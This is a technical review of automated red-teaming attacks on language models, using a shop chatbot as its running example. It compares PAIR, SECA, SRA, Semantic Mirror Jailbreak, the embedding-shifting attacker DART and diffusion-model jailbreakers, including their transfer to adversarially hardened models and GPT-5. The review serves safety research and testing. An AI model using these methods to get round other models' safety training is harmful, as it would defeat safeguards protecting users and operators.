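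Roth and colleagues report that their trained attacker succeeded much more often than the untrained paraphraser and comparable attacks that swap individual words. They counted an attack as successful if any of 48 paraphrases worked, which is generous. Still, some of the successful edits were tiny. In a sentence about packaging, the attacker changed "tendency" to "trend" and dropped a comma, and the classifier's prediction changed from neutral to positive. The attacker got more feedback during training than in the toxicity experiments, because it earned a reward for even partly lowering the classifier's confidence.

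Other designs replace cosine similarity with tests of meaning. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) rewards a paraphraser for confusing a classifier, and measures closeness by whether the original and the paraphrase imply each other. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) grades the target's reply on how well it serves the original aim ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$), each from 0 to 10, and combines the grades as

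$$\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

A reply with top marks for harm and detail earns 1 if it fully serves the aim and, with $a=2$, 0.2 if it barely does. A second reward scores the attacker's prompt by the same kind of multiplication, so a fluent prompt that abandons the original aim earns almost nothing. Unlike the sharp cutoff at $\alpha$, this scoring gives the attacker partial credit for partial improvement, but it doesn't limit the size of the edit. For example, "I'm always in a hurry for my tea, so what should I buy from you?" keeps much of the kettle question's purpose but almost none of its words.

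### Revising after each reply

In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the attacker uses this feedback to write the next version. For example, if the shop's chatbot answers with its own bestselling kettle, the attacker can ask for a comparison instead. TAP organizes the revisions as a tree, following several branches at once and dropping unpromising ones. Both methods come from research on jailbreaks, where the attacker can wrap the request in a much longer prompt.

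Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, adapted PAIR to keep the meaning fixed. Their targets answer questions from a supplied document, and a failure is an answer that is unfaithful to it. The attacker may reword only the question. Its reward is

$$R=S_{\text{hall}}-\lambda\,(1-S_{\text{eq}})$$

where $S_{\text{hall}}$ counts how many of five signs of an unfaithful answer a judge finds, $S_{\text{eq}}$ is 1 if a second judge finds that the two questions mean the same and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a large number. If $\lambda$ were 100, a complete failure obtained by changing the question would score −95, well below the 0 for a faithful rewording that achieved nothing.

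Two questions pass the equivalence test if each implies the other. "Which kettle boils slowest?" would fail, and so would "Which kettle boils fastest in hard water?", which adds a condition. "What's your speediest kettle?" should pass. This test is much closer than cosine similarity to what the shop cares about, but it depends on another model's judgement. Two people who checked a sample of 150 cases agreed with the equivalence judge at 0.68 and 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

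*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to write prompts and another to check them. A small, cheap model proposes several rewrites of the current prompt. A program keeps those that raise the target's probability of giving a chosen wrong answer, and a stronger model then rejects any that have changed the meaning. The best survivors go into the next round. The stronger model always compares a rewrite with the original seed, not the previous round's version, so small shifts in meaning shouldn't add up to a different question. The method needs the target's probabilities, which requires more than plain black-box access.

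They tested this on 347 multiple-choice questions for which every target initially favoured the correct answer. With up to 30 attempts per question, the success rate was 81% against Llama 3 8B, compared with 64% for the unaltered questions, and 37% against Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 10%. The unaltered questions also had up to 30 attempts, so repetition alone does not explain the gains.

Liang and colleagues report an equivalence error of 0.00, but the evidence that the rewrites kept their meaning is weaker than this suggests, because they measured the error with the same model that had already rejected every rewrite it classified as different. When two people judged a sample, they agreed with only 77% and 68% of the pairs that the model had passed. If the successful prompts were like those in the sample, some of the "wrong" answers may have been reasonable answers to a changed question. The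 rewrites were also generally longer and more varied in vocabulary than the seeds, so they would do badly under a limit on the number of edits.

Sharma and colleagues compared versions of these methods with attacks that swap individual tokens, on three datasets and five open models. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the 15 combinations of dataset and model. An attack counts as a success only if the equivalence judge accepts the altered question.

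| Attack | How it alters the question | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, simplified | Replaces words with synonyms | 0–10.7% |
| GCG | Replaces tokens, guided by gradients | 0–27.3% |
| PAIR | Rewrites the question after each reply | 4.2–48.1% |
| SECA | Proposes rewrites and checks their meaning | 14.6–60.7% |
| SRA | Keeps the question and appends up to three tokens | 6.0–81.5% |

SECA beat both token-swapping attacks in all 15 combinations, and PAIR beat both in 12. The comparison is not quite even, because Sharma and colleagues switched off AutoDAN's main search procedure and the attacks had different goals and different access to the target. PAIR and a black-box version of SECA also worked on newer commercial models. Against GPT-5-mini, PAIR succeeded on 15% to 42% of the questions the model had originally answered faithfully, and SECA succeeded on 24% to 70%.

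SRA had the highest rate in 12 of the 15 combinations. It never rewrites the question, so it cannot miscopy a word. Sharma and colleagues treat the added tokens as meaningless and caution against comparing SRA directly with the rewriting attacks. But for a tester who cares about edit size, SRA's result is the most interesting in the table because SRA explicitly limits the number of tokens it adds.

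### Discarding distant prompts and undoing edits

A filter is the simplest way to enforce a limit on edit size, and it works with any attacker. The attacker writes many candidates, and a program discards those below the chosen similarity. If one candidate in 20 passes, the attacker must write about 20 for every usable prompt. If the program filters the candidates before querying the target, the rejected ones use no queries.

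Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Mirror Jailbreak*, turn the search problem round. They look for the successful prompt with the highest similarity to the seed, not the most harmful reply within a budget:

$$\arg\max_{P'}\; S(P,P') \quad\text{subject to}\quad P' \text{ succeeding against the target}$$

Here $S$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings. A program swaps words for synonyms and a paraphrasing model changes the sentence structure, together producing an initial pool of 1,100 candidates per question. The search keeps only successful candidates whose similarity is within 10% of the best so far, then paraphrases them again, for up to ten generations. This limit tightens whenever the search finds a successful candidate with higher similarity. Li and colleagues apply the fixed cut-off only after the search, counting a question as a success if its best prompt has a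 similarity above 0.70.

By this standard, the attack succeeded on 66% of 100 harmful questions against Llama 2 7B and on 98.6% against Vicuna 7B, with average similarities of 0.73 and 0.92. The unaltered questions succeeded 1.4% and 32% of the time. However, the judge was a list of refusal phrases, and it counted any reply without one as a success, even if the reply was evasive or garbled. With over a thousand candidates for each question, such errors have many chances to occur. The similarity figures are sound, but they may describe prompts that did not get a harmful answer.

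A tester can also shrink an edit after it has succeeded. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) does this with instructions to robots. Once a slightly altered instruction has made the robot complete the wrong task, a program removes added tokens one at a time, running the robot again after each removal, and keeps the shortest version that still works and passes the paper's checks on wording. The median edit in successful attacks was between 2.4 and 5.4 characters, depending on the robot's model. The search also favoured small changes from the start, so it is unclear how much the final step contributed.

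Suppose the shop's attacker succeeds with "Hello, which of your kettles boils fastest, compared with others?" The program deletes "Hello" and the chatbot still names a rival, so the program leaves the word out. It then deletes "compared with others" and the chatbot no longer names a rival, so the program restores the phrase. The tester now has a smaller edit and knows which part of it matters. For a rewrite that replaces words, a program could restore the seed's words one at a time in the same way.

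Undoing edits greedily does not guarantee the smallest successful edit, because two changes may be removable together but not separately. If ten added tokens remain and the program starts over after each successful deletion, it can need up to 55 tests. Test results can also mislead when the target samples its replies, since a deletion may appear to break or preserve the attack by chance. Repeating each test makes this less likely but requires more queries.

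### Whether autoregressive attackers suit small edits badly

Nöther and colleagues object that an autoregressive model must rebuild the whole sentence and has no natural measure of the change. Both objections hold for the attackers they tested. Training is also difficult because the similarity score and the judge's score are available only when the sentence is complete, so the attacker needs many examples to learn which of its 20 tokens used up the budget and which one provoked the reply.

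Their experiments don't show that these difficulties are decisive. The trained attacker was a small paraphraser that reached its best validation score after two to five hours of training, and the prompted attackers used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 without fine-tuning. The paraphraser mostly kept to its average similarity budget but rarely provoked a toxic reply, a separate weakness that may be due to its size or training. In one printed example with the loosest budget, it reduced a question about a named person to "What", a zero and some punctuation, so its training was probably incomplete. Matching the number of parameters made the comparison with DART fairer, but it also meant testing the autoregressive approach only at a scale where it may be weak.

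The results for PAIR and SECA suggest that stronger autoregressive models can preserve a prompt's meaning when another model checks their work, and a model's general ability may well affect how often its attacks succeed. But a rewrite can preserve meaning and still be a large edit, and SECA's rewrites tended to grow. The word-level limit of Xu and colleagues controls edit size more directly, though they applied it in 2023 to classification tasks. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a strong autoregressive attacker to rewrite chatbot prompts under a strict limit on the number of edits. This finding is provisional because the literature is large and such a study could easily exist under another name.

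The regeneration problem may also be avoidable. An autoregressive attacker could write only the change, for example "replace word 4 with 'quickest'", and a program could apply it to the seed. The program would copy every other word and could count the edits exactly, which would answer both of Nöther and colleagues' objections. SRA already relies on exact copying when it appends tokens to an untouched question. It is an open question whether such an attacker would find as many failures as DART at the same similarity. Testing this would require giving both the same seeds, targets and number of queries.

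## An attacker that moves the seed prompt's embedding

DART (Diffusion for Auditing and Red-Teaming) shifts a prompt's embedding rather than choosing which words to change, and another model converts the shifted embedding into text. Because the shift has a length, the tester can set a maximum in advance.

### One round of training

Take "Which of your kettles boils fastest?" as the seed. Nöther and colleagues train DART by repeating these steps for each seed in the dataset:

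1. An embedding model turns the seed $P$ into a vector $e$.
2. A network reads both $P$ and $e$ and predicts a vector $\mu$ with as many coordinates as $e$.
3. The program draws a noise vector $n$ from a normal distribution centred on $\mu$.
4. It subtracts the noise, which gives the shifted vector $e-n$.
5. A method called vec2text writes a text to match $e-n$.
6. The target replies to that text.
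7. A toxicity classifier scores the reply, and the program adjusts the network by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method.

The network is T5-base, the same size as the paraphraser in the autoregressive comparison. It has a new final layer that outputs a vector instead of words. Training changes only this network. The random draw in step 3 lets the attacker try different shifts for the same seed. Nöther and colleagues gradually reduce the spread of the draws, and after training they use $\mu$ itself as the noise.

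PPO makes a noise vector more probable if it earned a higher score than expected:

$$L^{PPO}=\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(rA,\;\mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A\big)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the probability density of the noise vector under the updated network divided by its density under the network that drew it. The advantage $A$ is the score minus a learned prediction of the score for that seed. The clip function keeps $r$ between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$, with $\delta=0.1$ for DART. Suppose the predicted score for the kettle question is −8 and the reply scores −5. Then $A$ is 3, and the update makes that noise vector more probable. Once $r$ reaches 1.1, increasing it further doesn't raise the objective, so one lucky reply can't change the network much.

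This calculation needs the score but no gradients from vec2text, the target or the classifier, so DART can work with black-box access. The paper defines the score inconsistently, once as the classifier's probability and once as its logit. The logit would be far more useful, because replies to unaltered seeds have a toxicity probability of around 0.02%, and differences between them would be close to zero on the probability scale.

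### Turning the vector back into words

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, developed vec2text to show that stored embeddings can leak private text. They look for the text $\hat{x}$ whose embedding is most similar to a given vector $e$:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{x}\;\cos\big(\phi(x),\,e\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the embedding model. Nobody can try every possible text, so one model first guesses a text from the vector alone. The program embeds the guess. A second model then receives the wanted vector, the guess's vector, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected version. The program can repeat this many times. In one example, the first guess at a sentence about the painter Nabo Gass had the right name but the wrong birthday and birthplace, and a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the original. Three corrections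 restored the sentence exactly.

Vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages word for word, but only with 50 rounds of correction and several candidates kept at each round. With a single candidate, it recovered 41%. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the strongest setting and got 94%. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested instructions of 60 to 80 characters, which are closer to what DART handles, with at most five corrections and one candidate. Using GTR-base, an openly available embedding model, they recovered 11% exactly, ignoring capitalization. They also trained their own vec2text models, so the drop has several possible causes.

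Even if DART's network predicted no noise, vec2text might still change many seeds. For example, it could turn the kettle question into "What kettle boils the fastest?"

Both models inside vec2text are also autoregressive, so DART regenerates the entire sentence from left to right. Nöther and colleagues criticise other attackers for doing this. Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, reconstructs text from embeddings with a masked diffusion model. A future version of DART could use such a model to avoid left-to-right generation.

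### A penalty on the size of the shift

The full training loss adds a second term to PPO:

$$L=-L^{PPO}+\beta\,\max\big(0,\;\lVert\mu\rVert_2-\epsilon\big)$$

Here $\lVert\mu\rVert_2$ is the length of the predicted vector, $\epsilon$ is the budget, and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. The penalty is zero for a vector within the budget and grows with the excess for a longer one. With $\epsilon=0.5$ and an illustrative $\beta$ of 10, the penalty would be 1 for a length of 0.6 and 4 for a length of 0.9.

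This is a better training signal than the fixed penalty of −10 in the autoregressive comparison, which was the same however far a prompt exceeded the limit. DART can also compute the new penalty and its gradient directly from $\mu$ before generating any text, which is an advantage over an attacker whose prompt can be compared with the seed only once the sentence is complete.

The penalty still doesn't guarantee that $\mu$ stays within the budget. If a longer vector improves the PPO term by more than it increases the penalty, training will favour the longer vector. A larger $\beta$ makes this less likely, but the published hyperparameter table omits $\beta$, and Nöther and colleagues report no vector lengths, so it is unclear how often their attacker exceeded its budget. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey of diffusion-based attacks, mistakenly describes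 DART's budget as a "hard" ball around the seed's embedding. A hard limit would be easy to add, since the program could shrink any vector longer than $\epsilon$ to length $\epsilon$ before subtracting it.

The penalty also applies to the mean $\mu$, not to the noise that the program draws during training. GTR-base embeddings have 768 dimensions, so random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate has a typical length of about 0.28. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and that much noise, most of the shifts scored in training would be well outside the budget.

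Even a hard limit on $\mu$ would not bound the edit. The general search problem limits the distance between the seed and the finished prompt $P'$, while DART's penalty concerns the distance between the seed's embedding and the shifted vector. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert\phi(P')-e\rVert\;\le\;\lVert\mu\rVert+\lVert\phi(P')-(e-\mu)\rVert$$

The last term is vec2text's reconstruction error, which the loss does not limit. To guarantee that every prompt stays close to the seed, a tester would have to measure each finished prompt's distance from it and discard those that are too far away, as with any other attacker.

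### The budget as an angle

The relation between $\epsilon$ and cosine similarity depends on the length of the seed's embedding. Elaasar and Lopes state that the embeddings in their vec2text pipeline, including those from GTR-base, have length 1. Nöther and colleagues don't name their embedding model or give the length of its vectors, so the following calculation applies only if those vectors also have length 1. GTR-base is a plausible guess for the model. Seputis and colleagues report that the developers of vec2text released only two trained versions, one for GTR-base and texts of up to 32 tokens and one for an OpenAI model and texts of up to 128. DART's seeds have at most 32 tokens, which matches the limit of the GTR-base version.

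Picture $e$ as an arrow of length 1. The shifted vector must end inside a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the arrow's tip. If $\epsilon$ is less than 1, the direction furthest from $e$ is that of a line from the origin that just touches the ball. This line meets the ball's radius at a right angle, so the sine of the angle between it and $e$ is $\epsilon$, and the lowest possible cosine is

$$\cos_{\min}=\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$$

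That gives a minimum cosine of 0.995 for $\epsilon=0.1$ and 0.866 for $\epsilon=0.5$. With $\epsilon=2$, the ball contains every vector of length 1, even the one that points the opposite way, so the budget doesn't limit similarity at all. The same budgets would be stricter for longer embeddings. For a seed vector of length 2, $\epsilon=0.5$ would imply a cosine of at least 0.968.

The finished prompts were much further from their seeds than these limits. The table gives the range of average similarities across three targets and two datasets. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine $c$ lie $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart, and the last column subtracts the budget from that distance. (For an average cosine, the formula gives a root-mean-square distance, and the triangle inequality still holds.)

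| Budget $\epsilon$ | Lowest cosine within the budget | Measured cosine | Distance of finished prompt from seed | Distance beyond the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.40–0.53 | 0.30–0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.70–0.74 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.22–0.27 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.41–0.53 | 0.97–1.09 | none |

### How much text reconstruction could explain

At $\epsilon=0.1$, a shift within the budget accounts for at most a quarter of the distance. The rest must come from vec2text's errors, from shifts that exceeded the budget, or from both. Nöther and colleagues did not measure these separately, so how much each contributed can only be inferred from other experiments with vec2text.

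On Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, vec2text's first guess had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the target embedding. One correction raised it to 0.96, and 20 corrections raised it to 0.99. These similarities correspond to distances of 0.42, 0.28 and 0.14. Reconstruction error could therefore explain most or all of the gap at $\epsilon=0.1$ if DART uses one correction or none, but it would explain only between a third and a half if DART uses 20. Nöther and colleagues do not appear to report how many corrections DART uses.

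Vec2text may also be less accurate on DART's vectors than on Wikipedia. When Morris and colleagues tried it on clinical notes, the first guess reached a cosine similarity of only 0.78, although correction raised it to 0.98. A more serious problem is that a shifted vector may not be the embedding of any text, and vec2text learned only from embeddings of real texts. Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate, a total shift of about 0.28. Even with ten corrections, the reconstruction's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with the original, fell to 13% of its value without noise. Seputis and colleagues found the same trend.

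So a random shift about half as long as DART's middle budget can destroy most of the original wording. DART's learned shifts may be easier for vec2text to decode than random ones, but DART's loss doesn't directly reward accurate reconstruction. Vec2text probably accounts for much of the gap at $\epsilon=0.1$, though the evidence is too indirect to estimate how much.

As an easy control, the tester could pass each seed's embedding through vec2text without any shift and measure how far the result lies from the seed. This would also show how many of DART's successes come merely from garbling the prompt. The unmodified prompts in the paper's comparison do not provide this control because they keep their original wording.

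$\epsilon$ is still useful for controlling the average similarity. For every target and dataset, a larger budget gave a lower average similarity, and across five training runs with $\epsilon=0.5$ the standard error of the similarity was only 0.005. The shop's tester could find by trial a budget that gives roughly the average similarity she wants. She would have to train a new attacker for each value, since $\epsilon$ is part of the loss, and the similarity of individual prompts could still differ from the average.

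She would also have to check their meaning. In the image-caption encoder discussed earlier, adding "not" moved an embedding by 31% of its length. If DART's embedding model behaved similarly, a budget of 0.5 would easily allow an edit that reverses the meaning. A budget of 0.1 would be too small for that, although vec2text could still reverse the meaning by mistake.

### Why "diffusion" is a loose name

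Alotaibi and Ahmed define a diffusion model as one that learns to reverse the gradual corruption of data with noise, then generates data by removing noise over many steps. DART's network starts as an ordinary T5 model and predicts a single shift in the prompt's embedding; it does not learn to restore corrupted prompts. In the DART paper, "noise" means the edit itself.

Nöther and colleagues explain in their conference paper that they use single-step perturbations instead of iterative denoising. They described the method as "based on" text-diffusion models in an earlier abstract and as "inspired by" them in the 2025 versions, but they still call the network a diffusion model.

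Alotaibi and Ahmed put DART in a broader family of attackers that learn perturbations, and add that its loose name does not detract from the contribution. This seems right, but their claim that DART trains with diffusion-style objectives is harder to support, because its loss consists of the PPO term and the length penalty.

Nöther and colleagues favour diffusion because diffusion models can correct parts of a nearly finished text without starting again. In DART, only vec2text revises the text repeatedly, and it rewrites the whole text each time. DART's higher success rates at a given similarity therefore support learning shifts in an embedding space, but they provide little evidence of how well a true diffusion language model would edit prompts.

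### Short prompts, broken sentences and training time

Nöther and colleagues removed all seeds longer than 32 tokens because of problems with embedding longer texts. This would exclude many real customer messages, such as a complaint that gives an order number and explains what went wrong. They also used only single messages, though they suggest the network could take a whole conversation as input. They leave the choice of budget to the tester and concede that this choice may be difficult.

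Nöther and colleagues argue that a target's safeguards should cope with the small errors in most of DART's prompts, but accept that correct sentences might make failures easier to interpret. Seven of the nine printed DART prompts also break off in mid-sentence. If DART used the GTR-base version of vec2text, a likely reason is that this version was trained on Wikipedia passages cut off at 32 tokens. The same training may also cause it to lengthen short seeds. With $\epsilon=0.5$, a seven-word request for a café slogan grew to 21 words and gained references to blood and a cat. In some examples the target continues the broken sentence instead of answering, so the missing ending may have contributed to the toxic reply.

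DART trained faster than the autoregressive paraphraser. It reached its best validation result in 96 minutes against a small GPT-2 target, compared with 138 for the paraphraser, in 180 minutes against Vicuna 7B, compared with 292, and in 132 minutes against Llama 2 7B, compared with 289. Nöther and colleagues attribute the difference to faster text generation and faster convergence. Time to the best result is an imperfect measure of efficiency, because an attacker that soon stops improving also reaches its best result early.

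These times exclude training vec2text, which took Elaasar and Lopes about 32 hours on five graphics processors for GTR-base. A tester who can use an existing version can skip this step, but one who wants longer prompts or a different embedding model may have to train a new version before running DART.

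## Diffusion language models as attackers

A masked diffusion language model can fill in the beginning of a conversation when given only the end. If the shop's tester fixes the reply "The Heron boils faster than any kettle we sell", the model can propose customer questions that might have led to it. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Lüdke and colleagues use this ability to attack other models. Unlike DART, their attacker is a true diffusion language model, but it has no seed prompt to stay close to.

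### From a reply back to a prompt

An ordinary language model learns how likely a reply $y$ is after a prompt $x$, written $p(y\mid x)$. The tester wants the reverse, $p(x\mid y)$, which says how likely each prompt is to have come before a given reply. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(x\mid y^*)=\frac{p(x,y^*)}{p(y^*)}=\frac{p(y^*\mid x)\,p(x)}{p(y^*)}$$

Here $y^*$ is the reply the tester has chosen. An autoregressive model also assigns a probability to a whole conversation, but it generates text from left to right, so it cannot easily produce a beginning that fits a given ending. A masked diffusion model learns to fill gaps anywhere in a text. To sample a prompt, a program puts blanks before $y^*$ and keeps $y^*$ fixed while the model fills in the blanks over several steps.

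Suppose the reply about the Heron occurs 20 times in the model's training conversations. It follows "How do your kettles compare with others?" 12 times, "Is the Heron faster than yours?" 5 times, and other questions 3 times. The general question occurs 40 times altogether, so it gets this reply in only 30% of cases, while the question about the Heron always gets it. The model should still propose the general question 60% of the time and the question about the Heron 25% of the time.

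So this method favours common prompts that sometimes work over rare prompts that always work. This fits the finding that the prompts have about the same perplexity as ordinary text, but it means the method doesn't search for the strongest prompt. Lüdke and colleagues tried to correct for this by generating several candidates at each step and keeping the one that made the target most likely to give $y^*$. This guidance worked no better than using the same computation to generate more unguided samples.

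They also report that the judged harm of the target's replies rises steadily as the diffusion model fills in the prompt, and they take this as a sign that the filling process itself makes the prompts more harmful. But they averaged only over attacks that eventually succeeded, which by definition end with a high score, so some rise was almost certain.

### The chance of at least one success

One prompt fails with probability $1-\alpha$, so $N$ independent prompts all fail with probability $(1-\alpha)^N$. The chance of at least one success is therefore $1-(1-\alpha)^N$, the formula given earlier. With $\alpha=0.001$, this chance is 9.5% for 100 prompts, about 50% for 700, and 86.5% for 2,000.

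The value $\alpha$ is the share of the attacker's prompts that work on the target, so it depends on both models. It also varies between requests. If $\alpha$ were 0.002 for half of the requests and zero for the rest, the average would still be 0.001, but 2,000 samples would break only 49% of the requests. A tester therefore can't calculate the success rate from the average $\alpha$ alone.

### Why the same prompts might work on many targets

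Lüdke and colleagues expect prompts to transfer between targets because language models learn from overlapping collections of text. They imagine a reference distribution $q$ over prompts and replies, roughly the text that all the models learned from, and make two assumptions about it:

$$TV\big(q(x\mid y^*),\,p(x\mid y^*)\big)\le\varepsilon_1$$

$$TV\big(q(y\mid x),\,M(y\mid x)\big)\le\varepsilon_2\quad\text{for all } x$$

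Here $p$ is the diffusion model and $M$ is the target. $TV$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no text in common. The surrogate fidelity assumption, with gap $\varepsilon_1$, is that the diffusion model proposes roughly the prompts that really precede the reply. The target fidelity assumption, with gap $\varepsilon_2$, is that the target replies roughly as the reference would.

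Together they give a lower limit on $\alpha$. Call a prompt successful if the target's replies to it score at least $\tau$ on average. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the target's average can differ from the reference's by at most $\varepsilon_2$. Any prompt that averages at least $\tau+\varepsilon_2$ under the reference must therefore average at least $\tau$ on the target. If $S$ is the set of such prompts, the diffusion model gives it a probability at most $\varepsilon_1$ below the reference's, so

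$$\alpha\;\ge\;q(S\mid y^*)-\varepsilon_1$$

Suppose $S$ makes up 5% of the reference prompts for the Heron reply and $\varepsilon_1$ is 0.04. Then $\alpha$ is at least 0.01, and 100 samples include at least one success at least 63% of the time. The same lower limit holds for every target within $\varepsilon_2$ of the reference, which is why the argument predicts transfer.

The limit is probably not useful numerically. Small differences between two models at each word add up over a whole prompt, so $\varepsilon_1$ may be large, and if it exceeds $q(S\mid y^*)$ the limit gives no guarantee. Safety training is a further difficulty because it is meant to make a target refuse where the reference would comply.

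Lüdke and colleagues reply that their proof needs the assumptions to hold only for successful prompts, and that $q$ can be any suitable reference, even the safety-trained target itself. This keeps the proof valid but removes much of its predictive power. If every target serves as its own reference, the proof no longer explains why a prompt that works on one target should work on another. The evidence for transfer is therefore mainly experimental.

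### Results on 100 requests

Lüdke and colleagues used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which also supplies a reply for each one. Their diffusion model wrote 2,000 prompts per request without any contact with the targets, and they sent these prompts to six open models. Three of the six were versions of Llama 3 8B hardened against attacks with Circuit Breakers, MixAT, and latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs the model's internal states during training. A request counted as broken if the judge scored at least one reply above 0.5.

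| Target | Diffusion model, 2,000 prompts | Random character changes, 2,000 prompts | Paraphrases by an uncensored Llama 3, 2,000 prompts | Best of four other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | 100% | 100% | not tested | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | not tested | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | not tested | 70% |
| LAT | 98% | 6% | 59% | 20% |
| Circuit Breakers | 100% | 77% | 41% | 8% |
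| MixAT | 88% | 2% | 20% | 1% |

Unlike the diffusion model, the four other attacks (GCG, PGD, AutoDAN and PAIR) had the advantage of working on each target directly. When Lüdke and colleagues developed these attacks on Llama 3 and then tried them on other models, most did worse. GCG fell from 97% to 29% on Phi-4 Mini.

They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, using 100 prompts per request. The diffusion model's prompts succeeded on 53% of requests, compared with 13% for random character changes and 4% for GCG prompts developed on Llama 3. This is good evidence that the diffusion model's prompts transfer to a model whose weights are not public, though later models may respond differently.

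The 53% for GPT-5 is not directly comparable with the 88% for MixAT because the budgets differ. If every request were equally hard, 53% after 100 samples would imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.0075, and 88% after 2,000 would imply about 0.001. On that rough calculation, a single prompt was about seven times as likely to succeed against GPT-5 as against MixAT.

### Whether the sample budgets are fair

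The random character changes and the paraphrases used as many prompts as the diffusion model, but PAIR ran for up to 20 steps with one reply at each, a hundredth of the diffusion model's budget. Its low success rates on the hardened targets could therefore reflect its smaller budget as much as its quality.

Lüdke and colleagues also compare the computation each attack requires and find that theirs needs orders of magnitude less. They count only the computation used to produce the prompts, not what the target uses to answer them. This is a large omission for a method that relies on thousands of attempts. A shop with 200 seed questions would have to send its chatbot 400,000 messages.

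Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) compare the attacks more evenly in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, giving each attack 512 replies per request. Three members of the group also developed the original attack. The table combines their two sets of requests, 100 in all. The arrows show how success changes when the judge's threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8. CAT is a version of Llama 2 7B hardened by another form of adversarial training.

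| Target | Diffusion model | PAIR | Jailbreak-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99% → 68% | 99% → 84% | 100% → 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94% → 55% | 93% → 36% | 100% → 70% |
| Circuit Breakers | 84% → 29% | 48% → 8% | 57% → 15% |
| LAT | 79% → 19% | 68% → 8% | 86% → 28% |
| CAT | 71% → 16% | 78% → 16% | 95% → 43% |

PAIR's success against LAT rose from 14% in the original comparison to 68% here at the same threshold, even though this version generated 512 prompts without revising any of them. At both thresholds, Jailbreak-R1, an autoregressive attacker trained by reinforcement learning, beat the diffusion model on every target except Circuit Breakers. Jailbreak-R1 had the advantage of being trained on attacks, unlike the diffusion model, but these results still don't support a general claim that diffusion models are better attackers.

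The diffusion model's rates were also lower than in the original study. The smaller budget probably explains part of the drop, but Limbach and colleagues also found a bug in the original attack code and used a corrected version. It is unclear how much the bug affected the published results.

Human labels lower the figures further. In a separate run against Circuit Breakers, the diffusion model succeeded on 36.7% of requests at the judge's stricter threshold. One of the researchers then read all 65 replies that the judge had flagged, without knowing which attack had produced them, and the rate fell to 11.7%. One annotator's labels are not conclusive, but they give reason to doubt the 100% success rate reported against the same target at the looser threshold.

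The judge's mistakes can't explain all of the diffusion model's success. In the original study, the same judge evaluated 2,000 replies per request to randomly altered prompts and credited that attack with success rates of only 2% against MixAT and 6% against LAT, so repetition alone did not produce many false alarms there. But most of those replies were presumably plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and the diffusion model's prompts may draw more ambiguous replies.

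### What the paraphrases control for

Lüdke and colleagues added the paraphrases to check whether any large collection of fluent rewrites would do as well as the diffusion model. They used two autoregressive models, the standard Llama 3 8B and an uncensored version. The standard model succeeded on 34% of requests against LAT, 28% against Circuit Breakers and 12% against MixAT, partly because it often refused to write the paraphrase. The uncensored version did better, but still far worse than the diffusion model.

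This rules out volume as the main explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using a diffusion model, because the attackers had different tasks. The paraphrasers had to preserve the request and never saw the reply the tester wanted, while the diffusion model saw that reply and could write any text before it.

A fairer test would also give the reply to an autoregressive attacker, such as one of the "reverse" language models that researchers have trained to predict a prompt from its reply. Lüdke and colleagues object that these models need special training, and they do not test one at the same budget.

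Limbach and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison by training both kinds of attacker in the same way. Their method collects pairs of prompts for the same request, one that led to a high score from the judge ($p^+$) and one that led to a low score ($p^-$), and minimises

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(p^+)}{\pi_0(p^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(p^-)}{\pi_0(p^-)}\right]\right)\right]$$

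where $\pi$ is the attacker in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss discourages drift from the copy. The loss falls when training makes the successful prompt more probable relative to the failed one. The target only has to answer prompts, so black-box access is enough.

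With 512 attempts and the stricter threshold, training raised the diffusion attacker's success rate on 40 requests outside its training set from 25% to 72% against Circuit Breakers and from 23% to 45% against LAT. Jailbreak-R1 reached 38% against LAT, so the trained diffusion attacker led by only three requests.

PAIR's autoregressive attacker also improved on every target except Circuit Breakers, but it remained less effective overall than the diffusion model. It was slower to sample, so it had fewer rounds of training and less tuning. The gap may therefore reflect the diffusion model's practical advantage in speed more than any difference in what the two kinds of model can learn.

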